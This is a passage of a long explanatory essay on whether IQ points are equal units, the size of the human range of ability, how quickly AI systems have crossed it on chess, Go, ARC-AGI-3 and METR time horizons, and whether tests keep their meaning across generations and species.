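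We also can't use the formula for adults to test whether IQ points are equal on the Rasch scale, because it assumes the relationship is linear. Ruf's case studies allow a small check. Two boys aged five and a half had IQs of 145 and 132 and change-sensitive scores of 497 and 490. The average for their age is an IQ of 100 and a change-sensitive score of 475. The 13 IQ points between the boys correspond to 7 points on the Rasch scale, and the 32 between the lower-scoring boy and the average correspond to 15, so an IQ point is worth about half a Rasch point in both ranges. This suggests that IQ points are roughly equal on the Rasch scale, though two children are very little evidence.

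Growth scales also show changes that an IQ can hide. A child with a developmental disability might go from 450 at five and a half to 465 at ten, a gain of 15 points. The average for the child's age rises by 25 over the same period, so the child's IQ might well fall. In 2025 Farmer and Thurm compared several kinds of Stanford–Binet score in long-term studies of people with rare genetic conditions, and found that the growth-scale scores were the most valid for interpreting change in one person. On most of the scores that compare people with others their age, too many participants were at or near the lowest possible value.

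### Whether a good fit proves equal units

Michell argued in 2000 that psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, was a pathological science because it assumed that mental attributes were quantities, never tested the assumption and disguised the fact that it was untested. In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) partly agree, accepting that no result could contradict the theory of true scores behind the usual calculations of measurement error, because nobody can take the endless equivalent tests it relies on.

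They reply that the Rasch model and related models are different because data can contradict them. If Ann's odds of answering correctly were three times Ben's on easy questions but no better than his on hard ones, the Rasch model would be wrong about them. Researchers do reject such models when they fit the data badly. A test of the model also tests several other assumptions, such as that only one ability affects the answers. As with scientific tests in general, a failure therefore doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

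Michell favours a more direct check, which tests a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation. Suppose Bob does better on a hard question than Al does on a medium one. Then Bob's lead over Al in ability must be larger than the step in difficulty from medium to hard. Suppose Cat also does better on the medium question than Bob does on an easy one. Then Cat's lead over Bob must be larger than the step from easy to medium. If these leads and steps are quantities that add up, Cat must do better on the hard question than Al does on the easy one. If Cat does worse, they are not such quantities, however the scale is respaced.

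Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider the condition a useful check but not a requirement. Some questions may mislead very able people into looking for a complicated answer, and such questions could violate the condition even if intelligence were a quantity.

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, gives several reasons why a good fit is still weak evidence. Test makers usually begin with a large pool of questions and discard those that fit badly, so with enough effort they could assemble a test to fit almost any model. Psychological theories can sometimes explain why one question is harder than another, but not what would make a question require exactly twice as much ability.

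The most serious problem is that even a perfect fit doesn't determine how far apart abilities are. We can also write the Rasch model with division instead of subtraction, so that the odds of a right answer are ability divided by difficulty. Ann's ability is then three times Ben's, instead of 1.10 units higher. Both versions predict the same chance for every person on every question, so no answers could favour one over the other, but they give different gaps between abilities. In the adult Woodcock–Johnson figures, 20 IQ points are 14 W points, which multiply the odds by 4.7. The steps from 80 to 100 and from 100 to 120 are equal with subtraction, but with division the upper step is 4.7 times as large as the lower one, an even bigger distortion than the invented stretch produced.

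We could rewrite lengths in the same way, but we have reason to prefer the ordinary numbers because they add up when we lay two rods end to end. Binet complained that we can't do anything similar with intellectual qualities.

Physicists once had a similar problem with thermometers. *Measurement and Mind* recounts that the Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave owned two made by Fahrenheit, one filled with alcohol and the other with mercury. Both had the same fixed points, but their readings disagreed because the liquids expand differently as they warm. Each thermometer put temperatures in the right order, but neither could show which liquid had the right spacing. Physicists settled the question with a theory of heat that didn't depend on any particular liquid. Psychologists have no comparable theory of intelligence, so we don't know whether Rasch scores, which are equal units of log-odds, are also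 equal units of ability.

### What chess ratings measure

Chess players use a scale of the same kind every day. The rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo predicts a player's expected score against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

A player rated 2330 who meets one rated 2400 is 70 points behind. Since 70/400 = 0.175 and 10^0.175 is about 1.5, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 percent of the available points. This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question and more points per unit, since 400 points multiply the odds by 10.

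The prediction depends only on the difference between the ratings. A player rated 1430 should also score 40 percent against one rated 1500, and adding 1,000 to every rating would change no predictions, so a player rated 2400 is not 1.2 times as good as one rated 2000. The system also assumes that odds multiply. If Ann's odds against Ben are 2 to 1 and Ben's against Cat are 3 to 1, Ann's against Cat should be 6 to 1. Players can check this prediction, and it could fail if Cat's style troubles Ann.

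The size of a rating gap also depends on how much luck affects the results. Suppose the same two players never draw, and we rate them on best-of-seven matches instead of single games. The stronger player wins 60 percent of single games but 71 percent of these matches, so the gap is 156 points instead of 70. If the matches were long enough, the stronger player would almost always win, and the results would show only who was better.

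Michell raises the same point about the Rasch model. If test makers could remove every source of error, people would pass each question below their level and fail each one above it, and the answers would give only a ranking. He finds it paradoxical that more careful testing would destroy the measurement. A defender can reply that equal odds are a good unit for predicting results, which is all a chess federation needs. But 70 points at the bottom of the ratings might not represent the same amount of chess understanding as 70 at the top, and the gaps between weak, middling and top players compare very differently in ratings than in odds.

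### What survives if IQ only gives an order

If Michell is right about IQ, many ordinary statements about it are still true:

| Statement | Scale it requires |
|---|---|
| Someone with an IQ of 130 ranks above someone with 115 | Ordinal |
| About 98 percent of people score below 130 | Ordinal |
| A person with 115 will get better grades than one with 100 about two times in three | Ordinal |
| The gap between 100 and 130 is larger than the gap between 100 and 115 | Ordinal |
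| The gap between 100 and 115 equals the gap between 115 and 130 | Interval |
| Someone with 160 is 1.6 times as intelligent as someone with 100 | Ratio |

The statement about grades holds even if IQ points are not equal units, because we could check it by counting pairs of students, whatever spacing we gave their IQs. The same is true of the 9-point gap needed to rule out chance, since it concerns whether two people might really be in the opposite order.

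Some research findings depend partly on whether IQ points are equal units. Brown and colleagues found that where higher ability helped, each extra point helped by about the same amount. On a scale stretched toward the top, the same people's results would show each extra unit helping less and less. But outcomes would keep improving toward the top on either scale, so the evidence against a threshold at 120 does not depend on equal units.

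Whether one group is more intelligent on average than another can depend on how the scale spaces its scores, unless one group is ahead at every rank. Suppose two pupils have IQs of 80 and 120, and two others both have 105. The second pair has the higher average IQ, 105 against 100, but on the stretched scale the first pair averages 1,594 and the second 1,097. Whether a teaching programme helped weak pupils more than strong ones can also depend on the spacing.

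A ranking alone is enough to compare two gaps when one contains the other. In Yudkowsky's drawing, the gap between the chimpanzee and Einstein contains the gap between the village idiot and Einstein, so it must be larger. But the gap from the chimpanzee to the village idiot and the gap from the village idiot to Einstein don't overlap, so the ranking isn't enough to tell which is larger.

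## How far apart people are in what they can do

An IQ score gives only a person's rank. To measure how far apart the best and worst performers are, we need a scale with a true zero, such as the number of cards someone can sort in a minute.

### Wechsler's range ratios

In *The Range of Human Capacities*, published four years before his intelligence test for adults, Wechsler (1935) tried to work out how much people differ on scales like this. He found about ninety large studies, the biggest with nearly 100,000 people. The studies measured bodily traits, such as height and pulse, and performance on tasks such as tapping, sorting cards and running 60 metres.

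For each trait he pictured 1,000 people in order and divided the result of the 999th by that of the 2nd. He left out the 1st and the 1,000th because one mistaken measurement could decide a comparison between them. William Stephenson (1936), in a review of *The Range of Human Capacities*, lists some of these range ratios:

| Trait | Range ratio |
|---|---|
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
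| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Substitution test (a learning task) | 3.81 |

If you compare people near the top and bottom of a group of a thousand, the ratio between them is below 2 for most bodily traits and about 2 or 3 for most abilities. For example, a card sorter near the top is two and a half times as fast as one near the bottom. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than we tend to think.

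Two other entries in his list don't belong. He gives a ratio of 2.30 for IQ, but IQ in his day was usually a quotient based on mental age, so the ratio compares mental ages, not abilities. He also gives a ratio of 1.04 for body temperature, but it would be much closer to 1 if temperature were measured from absolute zero.

### How the task and the people change the ratio

Stephenson admired the book but thought Wechsler would have found larger ratios if he had looked further. University College London gave an intelligence test to about 400 entrance candidates each year. The 2nd person in a thousand scored 50 and the 999th scored 400, a ratio of 8, even though the candidates were presumably more alike than people in the whole population.

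He blamed the per-question time limit. Suppose one person needs 50 seconds for a typical question and another needs 70. If the limit is 60 seconds, the faster person answers nearly every question and the slower one almost none, though their speeds differ by a factor of only 1.4. With a limit of 90 seconds, they would get about the same score.

Even when a scale has a true zero, we can often measure the same performance in two ways. A typist who gets 99 percent of words right is only 1.1 times as accurate as one who gets 90 percent right, but makes a tenth as many errors. An employer who has to correct the errors will care about the second figure.

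The ratios also depend on who is left out. Wechsler excluded one person in a thousand at each end, which today would be about 8 million people at the top and 8 million at the bottom. Einstein would be in the top group on most measures of ability in physics. If an ability follows the normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 percent of the mean, Wechsler's ratio is about 2.5, but the ratio between people who are one in a million at either end is about 6. Wechsler's ratios are therefore good evidence about nearly everyone, but weak evidence about the distance from the village idiot to Einstein.

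### Output at work

Job performance is closer than card sorting to what people mean when they call someone capable. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) found that the standard deviation of output among people in the same job was about 19 percent of the average in simple jobs, 32 percent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 percent in highly complex ones. It was considerably larger in sales.

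If the average worker in a complex job produces 100 units, someone one standard deviation above average produces 148 and someone one below produces 52. The same arithmetic fails for people at the extremes, since 2.9 standard deviations below average would be an output of −39. The distribution must have a longer tail on the right. If we assume that the logarithm of output follows the normal curve, we can estimate Wechsler's ratio for each type of job:

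| Complexity of job | One standard deviation above average, divided by one below | Estimated range ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | 3 |
| Medium | 1.9 | 6 |
| High | 2.8 | 14 |

So the spread in simple jobs is similar to the spread in card sorting, and in complex jobs it is several times larger. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Hunter and colleagues adjusted them upward for range restriction, and Hunter's correction for range restriction in the dispute over job performance was probably too large. Intelligence also causes only part of the spread. Even if ability and performance correlate at 0.5, ability accounts for only a quarter of the variation in performance.

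### How fast people learn

On some definitions, intelligence is the ability to learn, so differences in how fast people learn might be more informative than differences in their output. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reported what they called an astonishing regularity in how fast students learn. They analyzed 27 datasets from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games, containing 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students, from elementary school to college.

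Their model is similar to Rasch's, with practice added. Leaving out the terms for how hard each skill is, it is:

logarithm of the odds of a right answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results from Koedinger's group. The typical student got about 65 percent of answers right at the start. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts at a skill to reach 80 percent, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate needed about 8 and 7 attempts. Koedinger's group inferred that gaps in achievement come mostly from what students already know.

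Whether the similarity in students' learning rates is "astonishing" depends on what one expected. The typical rate was 0.09 units of log-odds per attempt, and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.018, a fifth of the typical rate. If learning rates are normally distributed, the second-fastest of a thousand students learns about 2.5 times as fast as the second-slowest, the same ratio Wechsler found for card sorting. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, similarly objects that the rates are less alike than the language suggests.

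The estimate also depends on which attempts researchers count. Lee and colleagues refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in learning rates more than doubled in the median dataset, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. In nine datasets they could also fit short and long runs of practice separately, and some of the short runs gave a spread many times the original estimate.

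One possible reason is that students' improvement levels off. Suppose two students start at 50 percent and stop improving at 90 percent, one after 10 attempts and the other after 30. Over the first 10 attempts, the faster student gains 0.22 units per attempt and the slower one 0.07. But a straight line from the first attempt to the fiftieth has a slope of 0.04 for both, so the threefold difference disappears. Many tutoring programs also move students on once they have mastered a skill, so fast learners leave fewer records.

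Skycak also criticises the model for ignoring what students learn from the lesson before they start practising. If one student understands the explanation at once and another understands half of it, the model counts the difference as starting knowledge, though quick understanding is much of what people mean by learning fast.

Several groups have replicated the original finding. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, report robust support from a large and diverse sample of students, and *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) reports a similar result. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* used over 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course and found that students with weaker mathematics started lower but learned at nearly the same rate as the others. But a replication that fits straight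 lines to practice records of unequal length doesn't answer Lee and colleagues' objection, because it may repeat the same distortion.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *the myth of the fast learner*, Koedinger points out that the programs gave students good conditions for learning, with active practice and immediate feedback. Learning rates may differ more in a lecture hall, where a confused student can stay confused for an hour. The safest reading is that ordinary students with good practice material differ less in how fast they improve than in where they start, though we don't know how much less.

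### What adults can do

The most concrete evidence on ordinary abilities comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In its second round, in 2022 and 2023, it tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. It reports literacy and numeracy as levels, each defined by the tasks that people at that level can usually do. These numeracy tasks are from the first round:

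| Level | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Find which of four supermarket items has the earliest packing date |
| 1 | Work out how many layers are in a box of 105 candles, with 35 in each layer |
| 2 | Work out a traveller's expenses from the distance driven and a daily allowance |
| 3 | Choose the flat cardboard plan that folds into a given box |
| 4 | Combine percentages from a chart of how many years people spent at school |

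At Level 5 in numeracy, people can work with formal mathematical arguments and models. On average, about 25 percent of adults were at Level 1 or below, and 14 percent were at Level 4 or 5.

The literacy results were similar, with 26 percent at Level 1 or below and 12 percent at Level 4 or 5. In one task below Level 1, the reader uses a short report to identify which of three candidates in a union election got the fewest votes. In a Level 4 task, the reader searches a list of library books for one suggesting that claims both for and against genetically modified food are unreliable.

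The survey's scores run from 0 to 500 with an arbitrary zero, so we can't use them to say how many times more able one person is than another. But they show that large practical differences are common. An adult from the top eighth and one from the bottom quarter would need different instructions for a complicated tax form. Schooling accounts for much of these differences, and so does language, since many immigrants took the test in a language they had learned as adults.

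Memory span is a much simpler ability, and people differ less in it. Most adults can repeat between five and nine digits after hearing them once, so the top of this range is less than twice the bottom. Practice can produce much larger differences. In 1980 the psychologists Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described a student who raised his span elevenfold, from 7 digits to 79, with about 230 hours of practice, mainly by remembering groups of digits as running times. His span for letters remained about six, so his memory in general had not improved.

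### How small differences multiply

Wechsler thought geniuses were only slightly more capable than other superior people, but that this slight advantage led to vast differences in what they produced. Stephenson considered this inconsistent, because Wechsler also credited geniuses with a rare ability to perceive new relationships. Still, small differences in ability can lead to large differences in results when a result depends on several abilities at once.

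In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, whom Terman's project had tested and rejected, tried to explain why some scientists publish so much more than others. He listed eight factors in publishing a paper, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a result, knowing when to stop and writing it up. If the factors multiply, a scientist who is 50 percent better at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

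Few people are that much better at everything, so the spread in results depends on how closely the abilities go together. If the logarithm of each ability follows the normal curve, n abilities each have a range ratio of R, and each pair correlates at c, then:

range ratio of the result = R^√(n + n(n − 1)c)

If a result is the product of four uncorrelated abilities, each with a ratio of 2.5, its ratio is 2.5² = 6.25. If the abilities correlate at 0.5, as mental tests often do, the ratio rises to 18. With eight abilities correlated at 0.5, it is 2.5⁶ = 244. The positive correlation among mental abilities, called the positive manifold, therefore makes people's results much more unequal than they would be if the abilities were uncorrelated.

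People who think the human range is narrow can cite real data on memory span, and those who think it is enormous can cite real counts of scientific papers. Neither measure gives the "real" range, since a scientist's work depends on more than memory span, and a 244-fold difference in output doesn't require a 244-fold difference in any single process.

### The chess champion and the middling player

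Chess provides a longer scale than any of these. Roughly, someone who moves at random would have a rating of 0, a middling player 1000 and the world champion 2850. The champion is therefore nearly twice as far above the middling player as the middling player is above random play.

The comparison changes when the gaps are measured in odds, with the upper gap 133 times as large as the lower one. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, so the middling player's odds against the random one are 10^2.5, or about 316 to 1. The champion's odds against the middling player are 10^4.625, or about 42,000 to 1.

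Points are the better choice for a drawing like Yudkowsky's because they add up when we put the gaps end to end, whereas odds multiply. If we drew gaps of 316 and 42,000 side by side, the whole line would be a little over 42,000 long, but the champion's odds against the random player are 316 × 42,000, or over 13 million to 1. So "about twice as far" reasonably describes the chess gap and "over a hundred times as far" is misleading, though both come from the same ratings.

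The best chess programs have ratings of about 3600, some 750 points above the champion. That figure is shaky because programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another. If it is right, the human range covers more than three quarters of the distance from random moves to the best play any person or program has achieved. Most people hardly play chess, so the average player doesn't represent the average person, and much of the gap between 1000 and 2850 comes from years of study.

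### Similar brains and different results

Yudkowsky bases his claim that the human range is narrow mainly on the similarity of human brains. AI Impacts also replies that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's. Machines have long been able to do more than dead people can, and nobody took this as a sign that they would soon surpass living people.

The article also gives a reason to expect people to differ. Each generation has new mutations, many of them harmful, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many affect the brain, people will vary in intelligence. How much they vary depends on the balance between mutation and selection, so it is little evidence of how much engineering it would take to get from one level of intelligence to the next. This convincingly answers the argument from anatomy, but it doesn't show how wide the range is.

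In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander (2017) finds Yudkowsky's argument persuasive but is puzzled by AI Impacts' finding that computers took decades to go from mediocre to excellent at one task after another. Mutations are one of several explanations he considers, but he thinks they leave too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

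Alexander suggests that our brains may be badly suited to the tasks we use for comparison. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it is extremely slow. Similarly, a brain that can guide a hand to a flying ball may struggle to multiply two-digit numbers, and good chess players may have found a way to use more of their brain's power. Alexander doubts that this is the whole story, because driving uses abilities that evolution did give us, yet self-driving cars had by then spent years driving better than bad human drivers but worse than good ones.

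Another possibility is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance stays within the human range for a long time. A self-driving car reacts very quickly but may respond badly to an animal on an icy road. Alexander finds it suspicious that the average so often lands in the human range. One of his readers sensibly answered that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, so nobody organises one for compiling spreadsheets.

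Finally, humans might be so far beyond other animals that even small differences among us are large by comparison. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. As a real measure, he tries the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if you subtract (5 against 2) but smaller if you divide (3 times against 5), so a brain-size index can't solve the earlier problem of spacing.

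All four explanations could be partly right. The third needs the fewest assumptions, since we already know that machines have uneven abilities.

### Tasks that only the best can do

The claim that an IQ of 160 means 1.6 times the capability came from an online discussion. The person who started that discussion argued that human ability varies very widely. In mathematics, music, programming and many games, the typical practitioner seems much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. For some tasks, such as discovering general relativity before 1920, the typical human is no better than a chimpanzee or a rock, because none of them can do it.

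Another participant replied that the argument is circular. We think of general relativity as a supreme achievement because hardly anyone could have managed it. However narrow the human range was, the best people would succeed at some tasks at its upper edge on which everyone else would score zero. If we chose tasks at the lower edge, such as learning to ask for a glass of water, nearly all humans would look equal and chimpanzees would look far behind.

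The person who had made the argument accepted this and offered a better version, which compares people across a whole field, such as mathematical research, where tasks range from easy to very hard. This avoids the circularity, but training still affects the comparison. A thousand years ago the typical adult couldn't read, and schooling accounts for most of the change since then.

### Monkeys, children and adults on the same puzzle

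One participant proposed separating ability from training by comparing how quickly humans and monkeys learn something new. The example was a puzzle in which the learner picks the odd one out of three objects, with different objects each time. The participant cited a 1968 experiment by Strong, Drash and Hedges in which monkeys needed 1,470 attempts, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The gap between the best and worst humans therefore looked about as large as the gap between the worst humans and monkeys.

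The gap between monkeys and young children is larger than the gap between those children and the best humans only if we subtract. Monkeys needed 710 more attempts than the children, and the children needed 622 more than the best humans. If we divide instead, monkeys needed 1.9 times as many attempts as the children, and the children needed 5.5 times as many as the best humans, so the gap among humans is much larger. Calling young children the "worst humans" also mixes differences in age with differences in ability.

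Results for the same kind of puzzle vary widely between experiments. Thomas and Frost (1983), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys*, mention earlier work in which apes needed 530 to 640 attempts, fewer than the children in the 1968 figures, while monkeys needed 940 to 2,060. Their own four squirrel monkeys averaged 970 attempts on the easiest version, where the odd object differed in colour, shape and size.

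College students are far quicker than any of these figures suggest. Noble and Thomas (1985), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans*, tested sixty students on six versions of the puzzle, ten students per version. To pass, a student had to get nine of ten consecutive attempts right, so the minimum was nine attempts. Twenty-two students needed only nine, and the median was 9.5 attempts on the easiest version and 23.5 on the hardest. Four students never passed within the attempts allowed.

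A typical student needed about a hundredth as many attempts as a squirrel monkey on the easiest version. But the experimenters told the students to press the panel with the correct object. The monkeys got no such instructions and had to discover from the position of a hidden currant that there was a rule. They also had to get 36 out of 40 right to pass. Much of the hundredfold difference may come from the students being told what the task was. These experiments show that monkeys can learn an abstract rule and that humans usually learn it faster, but we can't use them to measure how far apart the village idiot, Einstein and the chimpanzee are.

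### How long machines took to cross the human range

The similar-brains argument also predicts that AI will cross the human range very quickly, which history can test.

Chess did not fit the prediction. According to Alexander, programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go was faster but still took about twenty years. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start, and in 2016 a program beat one of the world's best players four games to one. The last part went very quickly, since only six months earlier no program had beaten a professional in a fair game.

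When *ARC-AGI-3*, the set of games without instructions, came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

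The squared scoring formula makes the change look larger than it was. If a model completes every level equally efficiently, a rise from 1 to 79 percent means it went from using ten times as many actions as the human baseline to about 1.13 times as many. A person who needed twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25 percent, and the models passed that score within eight months. They hadn't quite matched the baseline itself on the standard setup, but Astra had on the adapted one.

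Some people expected progress from ordinary to exceptional reasoning to be much slower. The essay *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, written when OpenAI's o3 was among the newest models, argues that thinking has two parts, producing ideas and judging them, and that language models had only the first. By its rough guess, this limited them to about four dependent steps of reasoning, while serious research requires hundreds or thousands. Its best estimate was that AI capable of such research was more than ten years away.

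AI has advanced faster in mathematics than that forecast predicted. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of AI results. Solving such problems takes long chains of reasoning with no known answer to copy. The essay that made the forecast may still be right that producing and judging ideas are different abilities, but AI closed the gap between them much sooner than its author expected.

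METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids arbitrary units by measuring a model's time horizon: the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the longest horizon on its mostly software tasks was about an hour in March 2025, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

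Time horizons compare tasks, not people, so they don't measure the gap between a poor programmer and an excellent one, but they help explain why crossing times differ so much. If a machine's performance at some job doubled every 3.6 months, it would cross a human range of 2.5 to 1 in about five months, a range of 14 to 1 in fourteen months, and a range of 244 to 1 in a little over two years. Chess programs took fifty years to climb 2,850 points, an average of 57 points a year. A fast crossing can therefore mean that the human range is narrow or that machines are improving quickly, and in 2026 there is direct evidence that they are improving quickly.

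## Whether a test keeps its meaning across generations, species and machines

An IQ test treats right answers as evidence of an underlying ability. We can count how many puzzles a person, an ape or a computer program solves, but we can use those counts to compare their ability only if the answers depend on the same ability in all of them.

### Equal totals and unequal abilities

Suppose a mathematics test has two questions, a bare calculation and a word problem in English that requires the same calculation. Two groups of pupils take it, native speakers of English and recent immigrants who are still learning the language:

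| Group | Calculation right | Word problem right | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Recent immigrants | 90% | 30% | 1.2 |

The totals are equal, but the immigrants are probably better at mathematics and lose marks because of their English. A native speaker with a 90 percent chance of getting the calculation right would have about the same chance on the word problem. An immigrant therefore has a lower expected score on the word problem than a native speaker with the same mathematical ability. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same expected score on each part of it, whatever group they belong to.

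With only two questions, we can't be sure which is biased. Perhaps the immigrants' old schools drilled them in calculation, and the word problem is the fairer question. In a longer test, a question stands out if its results differ from the pattern shared by many others.

Researchers usually check for invariance by assuming that the score on each part rises with ability in a straight line:

expected score = intercept + loading × ability

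The loading is the number of points each unit of ability adds, and the intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. Researchers fit the formula to both groups and check first whether the same parts of the test go together in each, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the intercepts do. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, calls matching loadings alone a weaker form of invariance. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), we can't interpret a difference between two groups' scores unless the intercepts match too.

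For example, the expected score on a vocabulary subtest might be 10 + 2 × ability in one group and 8 + 2 × ability in the other. A unit of ability adds 2 points in both groups, but two people with the same ability, one from each group, have expected scores 2 points apart. If the group averages also differ by 2 points, the groups may not differ in average ability.

When a test fails this check, we can't treat a gap between the groups' total scores as a gap in ability. The groups might still differ in ability, and the test may still rank people well within each group. A biased test can also pass the check, because the method only compares parts of the test with one another. If poor English lowered the immigrants' scores equally on every question, the comparison would reveal no problem, and the handicap would look like lower ability.

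### Great-grandparents on today's norms

In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn examined studies in which the same Americans had taken two IQ tests with norms from different years. They nearly always scored higher on the test with the older norms, so average performance must have risen in between. He estimated that scores rose nearly 14 points from 1932 to 1978, or about 3 points a decade, and later found gains in many other countries. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

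Publishers respond by making new norms every 15 to 20 years, which can change whether a child is officially classed as intellectually disabled. If scores rise 3 points a decade, the average child scores 106 on norms that are 20 years old, and only about 0.8 percent of children score below 70, a traditional cut-off for intellectual disability, compared with 2.3 percent on new norms. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* reports that Tomoe Kanaya and colleagues found that diagnoses in American schools reached a low near the end of a test's use and rebounded sharply when a harder test replaced it.

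Over a century, the same rate adds up to 30 points. Typical adults of the 1920s would average about 70 on a current test scored with today's norms, and half would fall below the cut-off for intellectual disability. On the Woodcock–Johnson growth scale, the average adult of that time would be level with a ten-year-old today. But those adults ran farms, railways and governments, and Flynn concluded that the scores could not mean the same thing in both generations.

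The gains also differ too much between subtests to be a simple rise in g, the general factor behind the correlations between tests. If g had risen by one standard deviation, scores on a subtest with a loading of 0.8 on g should have risen by 0.8 standard deviations, or 12 IQ points. Vocabulary and Similarities, a Wechsler subtest in which people say what two things have in common, both have loadings of about that size, but Flynn found that American children gained about 24 points on Similarities and about 4 on Vocabulary between 1947 and 2002.

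His explanation was that people had learned to classify. In 1900, a person who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Schools now teach this, but it seemed irrelevant to people who dealt with real dogs and rabbits.

In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues ran the formal check for invariance on five pairs of samples from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. One pair was two groups of Dutch adults who took Wechsler's test about thirty years apart. Invariance failed in all five comparisons, and a rise in the underlying abilities alone could not explain the gains. People of different generations with the same underlying ability would therefore be expected to score differently on some subtests.

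The gains still have value, because sorting things into abstract categories is useful and today's children are better at it. But "people are better at these tasks than their great-grandparents were" is a much safer claim than "people are 30 points more intelligent".

The same caution applies now that scores have begun to fall in some countries. Among Norwegian conscripts, scores peaked with men born in the mid-1970s and then declined. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the decline between brothers, so the cause can't simply be that less intelligent parents were having more children. In a sample of nearly 400,000 American adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018, scores fell on pattern puzzles and verbal reasoning but rose on tasks that involve mentally rotating shapes. We would not expect a general loss of intelligence to raise any of these scores.

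### Apes and two-year-olds

People of different generations at least take the test in the same way, but an ape can't read the instructions. Cremieux, a blogger who writes about intelligence research, says nobody has developed a test that measures the distance between human and animal intelligence.

The nearest thing to a common intelligence test for different species is a set of tasks that Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, in a study published in 2007. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward under moving cups or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as following a pointing finger or copying how someone opened a tube.

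| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social | about 74% | about 36% | about 33% |

The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems and were twice as successful on social ones. Averaging the two rows hides this difference, because the resulting scores of 71 percent for the children and 52 percent for the chimpanzees look like a moderate lead in general ability. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these skills later give children access to all of their culture's knowledge.

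David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins objected that the comparison was unfair to the apes. The experimenter was human, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species. The children had also grown up in homes where adults constantly pointed at things, while many of the apes lived in sanctuaries or zoos. The chimpanzees kept up with the children on the physical tasks, which a human also ran, so being tested by a stranger of another species can't have ruined their performance in general. But the objection is serious for the social tasks, which depended entirely on reading a human's signals.

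Cremieux points out that adults would get nearly everything right on these tasks, so the human participants have to be young children. Comparing two-year-olds with apes can show whether their abilities are organised in the same way, but not how much more able an adult human is than an adult chimpanzee.

Researchers also disagree about how the abilities are organised. Some of the same researchers reanalysed the results in 2010 and found separate spatial, physical and social factors in the children, whereas the chimpanzees' physical and social tasks formed a single factor. Cremieux cites a later analysis by Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019), which found that a version of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy used for humans fitted the apes' results reasonably well. More than one structure can fit data from about a hundred chimpanzees and one short battery, so neither analysis can establish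 that the tasks measure the same abilities in both species.

### General factors in other animals

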